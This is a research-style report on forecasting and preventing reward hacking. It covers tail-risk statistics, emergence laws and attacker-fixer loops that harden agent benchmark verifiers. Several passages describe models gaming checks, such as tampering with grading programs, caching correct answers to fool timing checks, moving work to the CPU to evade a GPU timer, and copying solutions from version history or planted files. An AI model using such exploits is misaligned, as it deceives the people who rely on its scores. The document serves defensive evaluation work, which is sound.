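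The report should state the largest budget tried, because "no decline was found" means little without it. A more useful statement would be that best-of-n showed no decline up to n = 4,096 on 1,000 prompts, and that human graders found no exploits among the 1,000 winning answers. Any claim about n = 100,000 would be a forecast and would need its own evidence.

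## Extrapolating from small tests and scaling trends

A developer may test an agent on a thousand tasks, deploy it on a billion, and replace it with a stronger model a few months later. Running more tasks exposes rarer behaviors of the same system, while replacing the model changes which behaviors the system has. People call both "scale", so they can easily mistake a forecast about more tasks for one about a more capable model.

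### What zero failures in N trials shows

If N independent trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For example, 300 tasks without an exploit put an upper limit of about 1% on an agent's exploit rate. The limit is 3/N because, at that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is about e⁻³, or 5%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a suspected side effect.

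The rule gives an upper bound on a rate, not an estimate of it. A small trial produces a high upper bound even if the drug is harmless, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that assigning frequencies by this rule can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

Suppose a company tests five successive releases of an agent on 1,000 tasks each and never sees an exploit. It can be 95% confident that each release's exploit rate is below 0.3%, and pooling all 5,000 tasks lowers the bound on the average rate to 0.06%. Suppose it then connects the sixth release to a tool that can write to the database of scores, and the agent alters the scores on 400 of its first 1,000 tasks. The earlier bounds were correct, but they applied to systems without that tool, and even 50,000 clean tasks on those systems would have given no information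 about one that had it. The same would be true if the sixth release had gained a new skill instead of a tool.

### Forecasting rare behavior from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a clean test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure. Their method works as follows:

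1. For each test query, measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters at deployment, such as one in a million for a million queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

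The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the top end of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which this line is straight.

If we write the elicitation probability as 10^−k, the fitted line implies that k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries gives k = 6 at the top 1% of queries and k = 4 at the top 0.1%, the factor is 2/3.

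| Queries | k | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Testers who drew one response per query would have had about a 0.02% chance of seeing the behavior in this test. The forecast implies a little more than one occurrence over a million queries, but it is sensitive to the few data points it is based on. If k at the top 0.1% had been 4.5, the last row would be about 1 in 80.

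Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. In one set of experiments, where the queries sought instructions for dangerous substances from Anthropic's Claude models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

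Another experiment varied a model's standing instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test set has made the unwanted answer more likely than not, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

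### Kinds of input that the test set lacks

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test set can miss a rare but important kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed this with a game in which users try to get a secret password out of a language model. About one prompt in 300 belonged to an unusually effective kind. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, so a line fitted to the test prompts usually couldn't show how effective the unusual ones were.

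They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they evaluated.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that its riskiest scores do fall on a line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But when they left out a safeguard and used a fixed split of the prompts, the forecast improved while the model's highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Fine-tuning for predictability could therefore make a model's failures easier to forecast but also more frequent.

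Measuring small elicitation probabilities also takes many samples when testers sample whole responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by altering a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in five, and each such answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated probability for the original model is one in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

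Testers could use the same technique for exploits if they can build an altered model that uses them. An exploit that never appears in the altered model's samples adds nothing to the estimate.

### A new model on old conversations

OpenAI has forecast how often an actual exploit would occur after a new model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehavior in these responses as their forecast of the rate after release.

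Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half.

The exploit was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold if the environments had matched perfectly.

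That is encouraging for forecasts of behavior under familiar conditions. Williams and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence that the method would still work after a step-change in affordances, and old conversations may not include situations where a model would use a new affordance. The method also requires a finished model, so it can't forecast the behavior of one that nobody has trained yet.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

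To forecast the behavior of a model that has not been trained yet, researchers usually measure existing models of several sizes, plot the rate of the behavior against training compute or a benchmark score, and extend the curve. For example, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a new model's scores on public benchmarks to predict how much it would help people do harm, because experiments with people can take months.

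Extrapolating a scaling trend requires rates that are already changing. If every existing model scores zero, the data fit both a curve that stays at zero and one that rises sharply at the next model size. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for ordinary abilities, such as solving school mathematics problems. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

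They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, which falls as models improve. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they located the loss at which performance begins to rise above chance. They then fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are estimated from the data. To forecast the onset without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt.

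Snell and colleagues fitted the law to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true onset on all four benchmarks. When they withheld the stronger checkpoints to see how early a forecast could work, they could forecast up to 4.3 and 3.9 times ahead in training compute on two benchmarks, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the others. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's forecasts across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, which were for abilities that had already begun to improve. They also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start solving a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest model in the series had 70 billion.

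*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a system that predicts when an ability will appear during training. The system raised no false alarms in 18 training runs set up so that the ability could not develop. With so few runs, though, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

Average performance across many tasks tends to be easier to forecast than performance on a single task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a study by Owen that could predict total performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones. A particular exploit is more like an individual task, so it is probably harder to forecast.

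### From abilities to exploits

Snell and colleagues tested emergence laws only on abilities. Applying one to an exploit would require examples of the exploit for fine-tuning, so it wouldn't reveal exploits that testers haven't thought of. Testers might be able to forecast when future models will begin to use a known exploit without help, which would be useful when they can't fix the objective.

Fine-tuning could also change the behavior it is supposed to forecast, as the examples of cheating did in the Countdown-Code experiment. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. For exploits, fine-tuning might instead change only the model's propensity to use them.

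*SimHack* uses runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model will begin reward hacking during training, but the researchers already knew the loopholes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another method, which predicts reward hacking from measurements taken during training.

There is little basis so far for fitting curves to exploit rates across model sizes, because the direction of the trend varies. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models that handle images and text hacked less, but the 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the most favorable conditions. In Scale AI's audit, the rates rose and then fell across releases.

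A safety measure that works on small models may not work on larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined training that encourages a model to behave the same way when its input varies. The training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of ten runs at 70 billion, where hacking increased on average. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the true rate were still 58%, the chance of seeing no reductions in ten independent runs would be less than 1 in 5,000.

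A fixed set of tasks can also produce a misleading trend. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models hacked more often as tasks got harder. A stronger model finds the same tasks easier, so its hacking rate on them may fall even if it would hack just as often on tasks it finds difficult. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found no significant trend over time and couldn't rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. Testers could partly correct for this by giving each model tasks it solves about half the time.

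### When a line can be extended

Extrapolation is reasonable when the same mechanism produces the behavior across the whole range. Sampling more responses from one model meets this condition fairly well, because the probabilities stay fixed and only the number of draws changes. Across models, a curve fitted to failures caused by incompetence can't be expected to describe deliberate exploits, even if both count as undeserved passes.

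The data also have to include the kinds of input that produce scores in the tail. If the highest scores among a thousand queries all come from ordinary requests, the fitted line can be precise and the forecast still bad, as in the password game. Testers can check which inputs produced the top ten scores and search for kinds that are missing, but they can only search for kinds they can imagine.

Finally, the forecast is valid only if the model gains no new options after the test. A developer can check part of this by listing new tools and permissions, because people decide to add those. If the next release will be able to write to the score database, for example, the developer knows before running anything that the old trend doesn't apply. New skills are harder to list in advance, as are new ways a model may find to use tools it already had.

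### Gates that open gradually

The best argument for watching trends is that many new skills develop gradually. Suppose an exploit requires a model to complete four independent steps. As the success rate per step rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the success rate for the whole exploit rises from 0.01% to 0.8%, 6%, 24% and 66%. Testers who make 100 attempts with each model and count only complete exploits will almost certainly see none from the weakest model, and have only a slightly better than even chance of seeing any from the next. If they score each step separately, they can easily see the rise from 10% to 30%.

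*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research in which apparently sudden jumps in models' abilities largely disappeared when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. But Snell and colleagues still found a sudden onset on two benchmarks when they used a continuous score.

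Testers can score the steps of an exploit only if they know those steps, but they can also look for more general warning signs. They can test whether a model recognizes that a verifier is incomplete, as Beigi and colleagues did, or count failed attempts to get around a task, like those of the Tmax agent. These measures can rise before any exploit succeeds.

How much warning small tests and scaling trends give depends on how far apart the tests are. The best emergence forecasts extended to models with about four times the compute of those used to make the forecast. A developer who increases training compute tenfold between tests could see no sign of an exploit in one model and regular use of it in the next.

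## Attacking an objective with today's strongest search

Besides forecasting what stronger systems will exploit, developers can tell a capable existing model to earn the reward without doing the task, then fix the flaws it exploits. This attack finds exploits that an agent working normally would seldom try, but only those that the attacking model, a surrogate for future optimizers, can find. The *surrogate-optimizer gap* is the set of exploits that a future optimizer can find but the surrogate misses.

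Testers can estimate this gap for two existing models, though nobody can measure it for a model that doesn't exist yet. First they harden the objective by closing the exploits the weaker model finds, until it finds no more or the budget runs out. Then they attack the hardened objective with the stronger model, which they didn't use for the hardening.

Suppose the weaker model finds exploits in 60 of 100 tasks and the developers close them all. The weaker model's second attack succeeds on no tasks, but the stronger model's attack succeeds on 15. Those 15 tasks are the gap for this pair of models. In practice, the estimate also includes exploits the weaker model found but the developers couldn't close.

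### Attacker, fixer and solver

In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the hardening step with three language-model agents that take turns:

1. The attacker (the "hacker") tries to get full marks without solving the task. It has three attempts per round, and later attempts see summaries of the earlier failures.
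2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the verifier or the task's environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop includes a solver because a verifier that rejects everything would be safe from exploits but useless. Both this loop and a later version let the attacker read the verifier, which made the defenses much stronger. Fixers could also share general repairs between tasks. The final verifier for one task combined repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

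The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if all three attempts in a round fail, in which case the task counts as robust against that attacker. Three failures are weak evidence, though, because an attacker that succeeds in 20% of attempts will fail three times in a row about half the time.

In October, Zeng and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, published a stricter version. In it, a task can count as robust only if the loop has already accepted at least one repair and no earlier attempt on the current version of the task has reached full marks. The second condition prevents a few unlucky attempts from overriding an earlier success. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds.

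In this version, each repair must also pass three gates. A reviewer model rejects edits that weaken real checks, hide the tests or change what counts as finishing the task. The loop then replays known honest solutions, which must all still pass. Finally, a solver that sees only the original instructions must complete the task from scratch. On one task, all 11 known solutions still passed after an edit, but the edit failed the last gate because a new honest solution needed a file that the edit had stopped sending to the verifier. The fixer restored the file and kept its new checks.

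When Zeng and colleagues removed all three gates, Claude Opus 5's success rate at honest work on the hardened tasks fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Its attacks also succeeded slightly less often, probably in part because the verifiers rejected more submissions overall.

### Zero successes on KernelBench

In KernelBench, an agent writes faster versions of programs for graphics chips and is rewarded for the measured speedup. Zhong and colleagues hardened it using Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker Google model, as both attacker and fixer. They held out Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

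Against the original verifier, 76% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and 61% of Opus 4.7's succeeded. Both rates had fallen to 0% by round 8 and stayed there until the last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro also tried 15 exploit strategies that other teams had published, and its success rate with those fell from 62% to 0%.

These figures come from one task and 49 unaided attacks per model. The tasks all use the same verifier and differ only in the program to speed up, so one task may represent the others fairly well. But a model with zero successes in 49 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 6% (at 95% confidence).

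The loop's raw output also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save computing time, the researchers had used the benchmark's reference solution in place of a solver agent. That solution never used the standard method for submitting custom code, so nothing failed when the fixer blocked that method. The researchers later had the fixer relax two defenses, which brought honest success back to 98% and left attack success at 0%. But relaxing the same defenses in the verifier from round 5 raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success from 0% to 61%, so at that stage the defenses that blocked honest solutions were also blocking many attacks.

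### Partial success on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench's command-line tasks vary much more, and each has its own tests. On 77 of them, the same Gemini 3 Flash loop cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks only from 39.2% to 16.7%. Given three attempts per task, Pro broke 55.8% of the tasks before hardening and 30.3% after. When Pro also had published strategies as hints, hardening cut its success rate from 50% to 39%.

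Honest success also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though this run used a real solver agent. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check against a reference calculation. The check blocked faked results but also rejected honest solutions that reasonably changed the formula. If the verifiers had only become stricter with all solutions, attack success would have fallen in the same proportion as honest success, to about 34%. So most of the fall to 16.7% reflects verifiers getting better at telling attacks from honest solutions.

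Sharing repairs between tasks had a similar drawback. It lowered attack success from 24.0% to 16.9% but also lowered honest success from 72.6% to 64.8%.

Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the verifier. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no check on the final state can show whether the agent overwrote the file first.

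### Fifteen rounds against Claude Opus 5

Zeng and colleagues begin by separating the verifier from the agent. When the agent finishes, only the output files on a list go to a fresh environment, where the verifier grades them. This prevents the agent from tampering with the grading programs, unless the list lets altered copies through. The loop starts from this separated version and can repair both the list and the verifier.

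They hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, and then attacked them with stronger models under three conditions. The attacker received only the task, or also descriptions of eight published exploit strategies, or the verifier's code without those descriptions. For Opus 5, the share of successful attempts changed as follows:

| Version | Honest work | Attack, no hints | Attack, published strategies | Attack, verifier readable |
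|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The success rate of attacks without hints had nearly stopped falling by round 5. Over the next ten rounds, however, the success rate of attacks by an Opus 5 that could read the verifier fell by another 10 percentage points, so the loop was still closing real exploits. Testers who used only attacks without hints would have concluded that those rounds were a waste of money.

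Separation accounts for more than two-thirds of the fall in attacks without hints, but it barely affected attackers that could read the verifier. Repair alone also did little against these attackers, which still succeeded in 92.8% of attempts in a run with all 15 rounds but no separation. Only the two together brought the rate down to 63.1%, presumably because repairing individual checks achieves little while an agent can still replace the programs that run them.

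The remaining successes were concentrated on certain tasks. If every attempt had had the same 63.1% chance of success, Opus 5 would have broken about 95% of the tasks within three attempts. It broke 71.6%, and nearly nine in ten of its attempts on those tasks succeeded. The loop had therefore made some tasks much harder to exploit and left others almost as easy as before. A developer could drop the tasks that are still easy to exploit from training, which would be impossible if every task were moderately exploitable.

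The result also depends on the benchmark. The table below compares Opus 5's success per attempt on the original tasks and on the fully hardened ones. It includes SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attack, no hints | Attack, verifier readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 102 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| SETA | 155 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |
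| KernelBench | 53 | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |

Without hints, Opus 5 made about 159 attacks on KernelBench's hardened tasks, and none succeeded. When it could read the verifier, it broke 89% of those tasks. The exploits already existed, and Opus 5 could use them once it had found them. The attackers in June couldn't read the verifier either, so the June result of 0% doesn't show that few exploits were left.

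### Repairing once or repairing repeatedly

Collecting many attacks and repairing them all together takes less work than the full loop. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task on the separated Terminal Bench tasks before making a single repair. With the gates in place, attacks by an Opus 5 that could read the verifier succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after this repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Honest success rates were similar, at 93.8% and 91.2% respectively.

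Without the gates, fewer attacks succeeded against the single repair (72.5%), but honest success also fell, to 83.0%. The attack figure is fairly compared with the 57.5% for the full loop of repeated repair, also without gates. Repeated repair was ahead by 15 to 20 percentage points with or without the gates.

The loop has an advantage over a single repair because a repair can introduce new weaknesses, which attacks on the original verifier can't reveal. In one task, an agent must correct a bug in an astronomy program. Both methods added tests that the agent couldn't edit. The single repair still relied on a comparison function that submitted code could alter, and Opus 5 broke the repaired verifier in all three attempts. In the loop, the attacker found that weakness in the repaired version, the fixer removed it, and several more rounds of attack and repair followed. Opus 5 then failed to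 break the final version in all three attempts.

The loop also used more computing power, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. The model calls that Zeng and colleagues could track cost about $153 for the full loop and $25 for the single repairs. Their single-repair method could make up to 45 attack calls per task, in 15 rounds of three, but it could stop after 15 successes.

Repeated repair left one KernelBench task exploitable. The attacker gave correct answers while the verifier was checking them and meaningless ones while it was timing the program. The fixer made the verifier check every timed answer, and the attacker responded by storing one correct answer and returning it each time. The fixer then supplied new inputs for every run. After this fifth repair, three attacks failed and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 found a different exploit that did the work on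 the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

### How many tasks are exploitable

The two teams also reported how many tasks models could exploit in five command-line benchmarks without reading the verifier. Zhong and colleagues found 323 out of 1,968 (16%), while Zeng and colleagues found 409 out of 1,860 (22%). Both teams counted 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models, so extra attacks can't explain the difference.

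Both reports list 238 exploitable SETA tasks. Their counts differ only for the Terminal Bench family, where the first report lists 85 exploitable tasks and the second lists 171. For the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the share of exploitable tasks is 15% in the first report and 53% in the second. Both teams say they removed duplicates among overlapping collections, and differences in how they did so are a likely cause of the discrepancy. Until someone reconciles the counts, neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how common exploitable tasks are. Both are probably too low, since they count only tasks that these models broke without seeing the verifier.

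### Closing a route and closing a channel

A repair can block the recorded exploit but leave the underlying flaw in place. Luo and colleagues, whose audit of commercial models found many solutions copied from version history, repaired three of the tasks involved. They use *route closure* to mean that repeating the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information, and *empirical channel closure* to mean that no fresh attempt by a specified set of agents, with a specified budget, retrieves it by any route.

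The first case was a programming task in which an agent had copied the solution from the project's history. The task's settings also named the version containing the solution, but in a field that the software running the test never used. Deleting that field would have looked like a fix but changed nothing. The fix that worked was to remove the solution from the environment the agent received.

In the second case, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three models downloaded an existing one instead. Each found it at a different address, so blocking one address would have stopped only one of them. Luo and colleagues blocked all external network access. They then gave each model three new attempts, and Fable 5 passed once, by doing the geometry itself. The task was still solvable, but much harder than the original scores suggested.

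In the third, they removed the route through version history, and repeating the recorded exploit retrieved nothing. But a readable copy of the protected test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they removed the copy, a new run with two models produced one honest pass and no access to the protected test. That run was too small to show that no route remained. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding a route, even eight attempts would all miss it about 29% of the time.

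The June result on KernelBench also comes from a replay. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against the verifier from each round. They argue that this is equivalent to running new attacks, because the attackers never saw the verifier or learned whether they had passed, and so would have submitted the same programs. That is right for attackers that get no feedback, but reinforcement learning gives the optimizer feedback after every attempt, so when a repair blocks one exploit, the optimizer can try another. Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks against each version, which is closer to what a repaired objective will face.

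### Searching for flaws in a reward model

Developers can repair a verifier by changing its code, but they usually have to retrain a reward model on examples that it misjudged, so they need a search that produces those examples. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, built such a search for chat models that should refuse harmful requests. They tested a 4-billion-parameter reward model together with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

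An attacking model with 8 billion parameters composes each request from a harmful topic, an assumed identity, a goal and a persuasive tactic. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe one, and the reward model scores both. The policy then answers the same request, and a judge model rates how harmful the policy's answer is. The policy, the reward model or both may fail.

The cases most relevant to capability-gated failures are those where only the reward model fails. In these cases, the reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer that the policy wouldn't currently write. A test that scored only the policy's own answers would miss this flaw, but later training could teach the policy to write such answers. The attacker writes the harmful answer itself, so it tests a part of the objective that the current policy doesn't reach.

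The search also samples components uniformly for the first 500 rounds, then adjusts to what has worked. Each successful attack multiplies the weight of the components it used by up to 1.4, subject to a cap, and makes related components more likely to be chosen. Policies repaired with examples from this adaptive search gave safe answers to 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, compared with 88% for policies repaired with examples from uniform sampling.

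Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model first and then used it to train the policy, since a flawed reward model would have kept reinforcing the same harmful answers. The discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round of attacks. The reward model's accuracy on the hardest safety questions in a separate benchmark rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its accuracy on harmless requests that only sound dangerous fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

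This is good evidence that the repair worked against this kind of search. It doesn't estimate the surrogate-optimizer gap, because the second round didn't include a stronger, held-out attacker. Liang and colleagues got similar safety scores when they repeated the whole process with an attacking model from another family, but this changed the model used for hardening rather than the one that attacked afterwards. The discovery rate also combines failures of the policy with failures of the reward model, so a policy that had learned to refuse more often would lower the rate even if the reward model had improved little.

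The search covers only harmful content that can be described with its list of topics and tactics. Liang and colleagues note that it may miss long conversations and isn't designed for attacks that append optimized strings of characters. A reward model could pass this search and still prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

### What a failed attack supports

When an attack fails, testers can conclude that the objective withstood that attacker, with that access and number of attempts, but not that it is robust in general. A useful report would include these details, for example that Opus 5, without seeing the verifier, broke 17.6% of 102 tasks within three attempts each.

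The number of attempts matters most when the objective will be used for training, because a training run may attempt a task hundreds of times as often as the test did. If three attempts at a task all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Zeng and colleagues report that 201 of the 295 tasks (68%) that Opus 5 could originally exploit without hints resisted all three attempts after hardening. Those tasks are very likely safer as a group, but three attempts give little evidence about any one of them.

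The result also depends on which exploits the judge can detect. In Zeng and colleagues' loop, a judge model labels each rewarded attempt as an exploit or an honest solution, and only exploits go to the fixer. An exploit mislabeled as an honest solution therefore remains unfixed. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the final attacks, including its own, so an exploit that both judges missed would not appear in the results. Repeated hardening could leave a verifier whose remaining exploits are mostly hard for judges to detect.

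The test is stricter than ordinary use in one respect, because the attackers were told to cheat, whereas a deployed agent is usually told to do the task. If an attacker that is trying hard fails, an equally capable agent without those instructions should seldom succeed, as long as it has no more access or attempts. Since the attackers are already trying to cheat, the test measures their opportunity and ability to do so. This makes it more informative about a future model's options than a count of how often today's agents cheat unprompted.

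### Today's gap as a stand-in for tomorrow's

Luna's defenses against Opus 5 are useful evidence about the future only if the step from Luna to Opus 5 resembles the step from today's best model to a later one. There is some evidence that it does. When the verifier was readable, Luna's hardening lowered the success rates of three attackers by 33 percentage points (Sol), 36 (Opus 5) and 43 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Luna and Sol are both GPT-5.6 models, so Sol's rate should have fallen most if Luna's defenses worked mainly against related models, but it fell least.

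But the remaining success rates range from 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63% for Opus 5, so the estimate depends substantially on which model attacks. Three attackers are too few to show how the rate would change with a more capable one.

Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation tend to know the same exploits because they learn from similar data. They infer that the loop suits training in which the attacker and the policy are models of the same class, and that it can protect against later generations if developers keep updating the attacker. The same argument implies that using current models as both attacker and defender makes the test lenient, since a next-generation model should find more exploits that the defender missed.

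In a better test, researchers would freeze a set of hardened verifiers, wait for a new generation of models, and use those models to attack the verifiers without any further repairs. The October verifiers are suitable for this, and GPT-6 Astra, which appears in Luo and colleagues' audit, is an obvious first attacker. Repeating the test with different intervals between defender and attacker would show whether the gap grows steadily or jumps when models gain a new skill.

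Developers can also keep the gap small by hardening again whenever a better attacker becomes available. This is affordable, since the full loop cost about $1.45 per task in tracked model calls on Terminal Bench. But a model's skills grow as it trains on the objective, and the newest available attacker may already be out of date by then. Zeng and colleagues suggest running the loop alongside training and strengthening the attacks as the policy improves, but leave this to future work.

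Hardening with a weaker model also requires honest solutions, which limits the tasks it can cover. The loop accepts a repair only if the solver can complete the task, so Zeng and colleagues had to leave out tasks that Luna couldn't solve. Developers will want to train stronger models on harder tasks, which need honest solutions from people or from the stronger model itself. If the stronger model helps build the defenses, it is no longer a held-out attacker.

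## Granting extra access and information in tests

The weak models that hardened verifiers for Zeng and colleagues could read the verifier's code, which most agents cannot do. Testers grant this kind of access to make up for missing skill. A stronger system might work out by itself how a verifier assigns reward, so testers give a weaker system the code and see whether it finds an exploit. If it does, developers can fix the problem before anyone builds a system that could find it unaided. The method is a limited, practical counterpart to Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, which designers can run only as a thought experiment.

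Extra access or information can more than make up for a model's lower capability. On the original Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time with the verifier's code, while those of the stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded 69.9% of the time without it. But models with equal success rates may use different exploits, and this kind of test is useful mainly to the extent that the exploits are the same.

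### Five kinds of grant

| Grant | Example | Gate it mainly opens |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The verifier's code, or a description of a known exploit | Discovery |
| Permissions | The right to edit a file that a deployed agent couldn't change | Access |
| Tools | An internet connection, or a script that performs a difficult step | Access, and execution if the tool does what the model can't |
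| Time and retries | More attempts, or memory of earlier ones | Discovery and execution |
| Planted opportunities | A copy of the answers left within reach | Access |

More information doesn't always help an attacker. After Zeng and colleagues moved the Terminal Bench verifiers to a separate environment, all three attacking models did worse with descriptions of published exploit strategies than with no hints. The strategies predated the change and probably led the models to waste attempts on exploits that no longer worked. Testers who ran only the attack with hints would have thought the verifiers safer than they were.

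Extra attempts can make up for less skill when the weaker model has some chance of success. If a strong model finds an exploit in one attempt out of 10 and a weak one in one out of 1,000, the weak model needs roughly 100 times as many attempts. If the exploit requires an idea that the weak model never generates, no number of attempts is enough.

Memory makes retries more effective. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The researchers had planted the secret word in a file. Models often played several games before they found the file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A test of one game per model would have missed much of this cheating.

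### What the verifier's code added

To measure the effect of access, Zeng and colleagues ran their hardening loop on the same 102 Terminal Bench tasks with and without giving the weak attacker, GPT-5.6 Luna, the verifier's code. Opus 5 then attacked each task in both hardened sets three times. The columns show how often its attempts succeeded.

| Version | Honest work | Attack, no hints | Attack, published strategies | Attack, verifier readable |
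|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated, before the loop | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Hardened without the code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
| Hardened with the code | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Over the whole loop, the same weak model lowered the success rate of Opus 5's best-informed attacks by 33 percentage points with the code but by only 5 without it. The gap could be partly because an attacker without the code runs out of ideas and ends the loop early. But that can't explain all of it, since two rounds with the code had already brought the rate down to 76.8%, well below the rate after the complete run without it.

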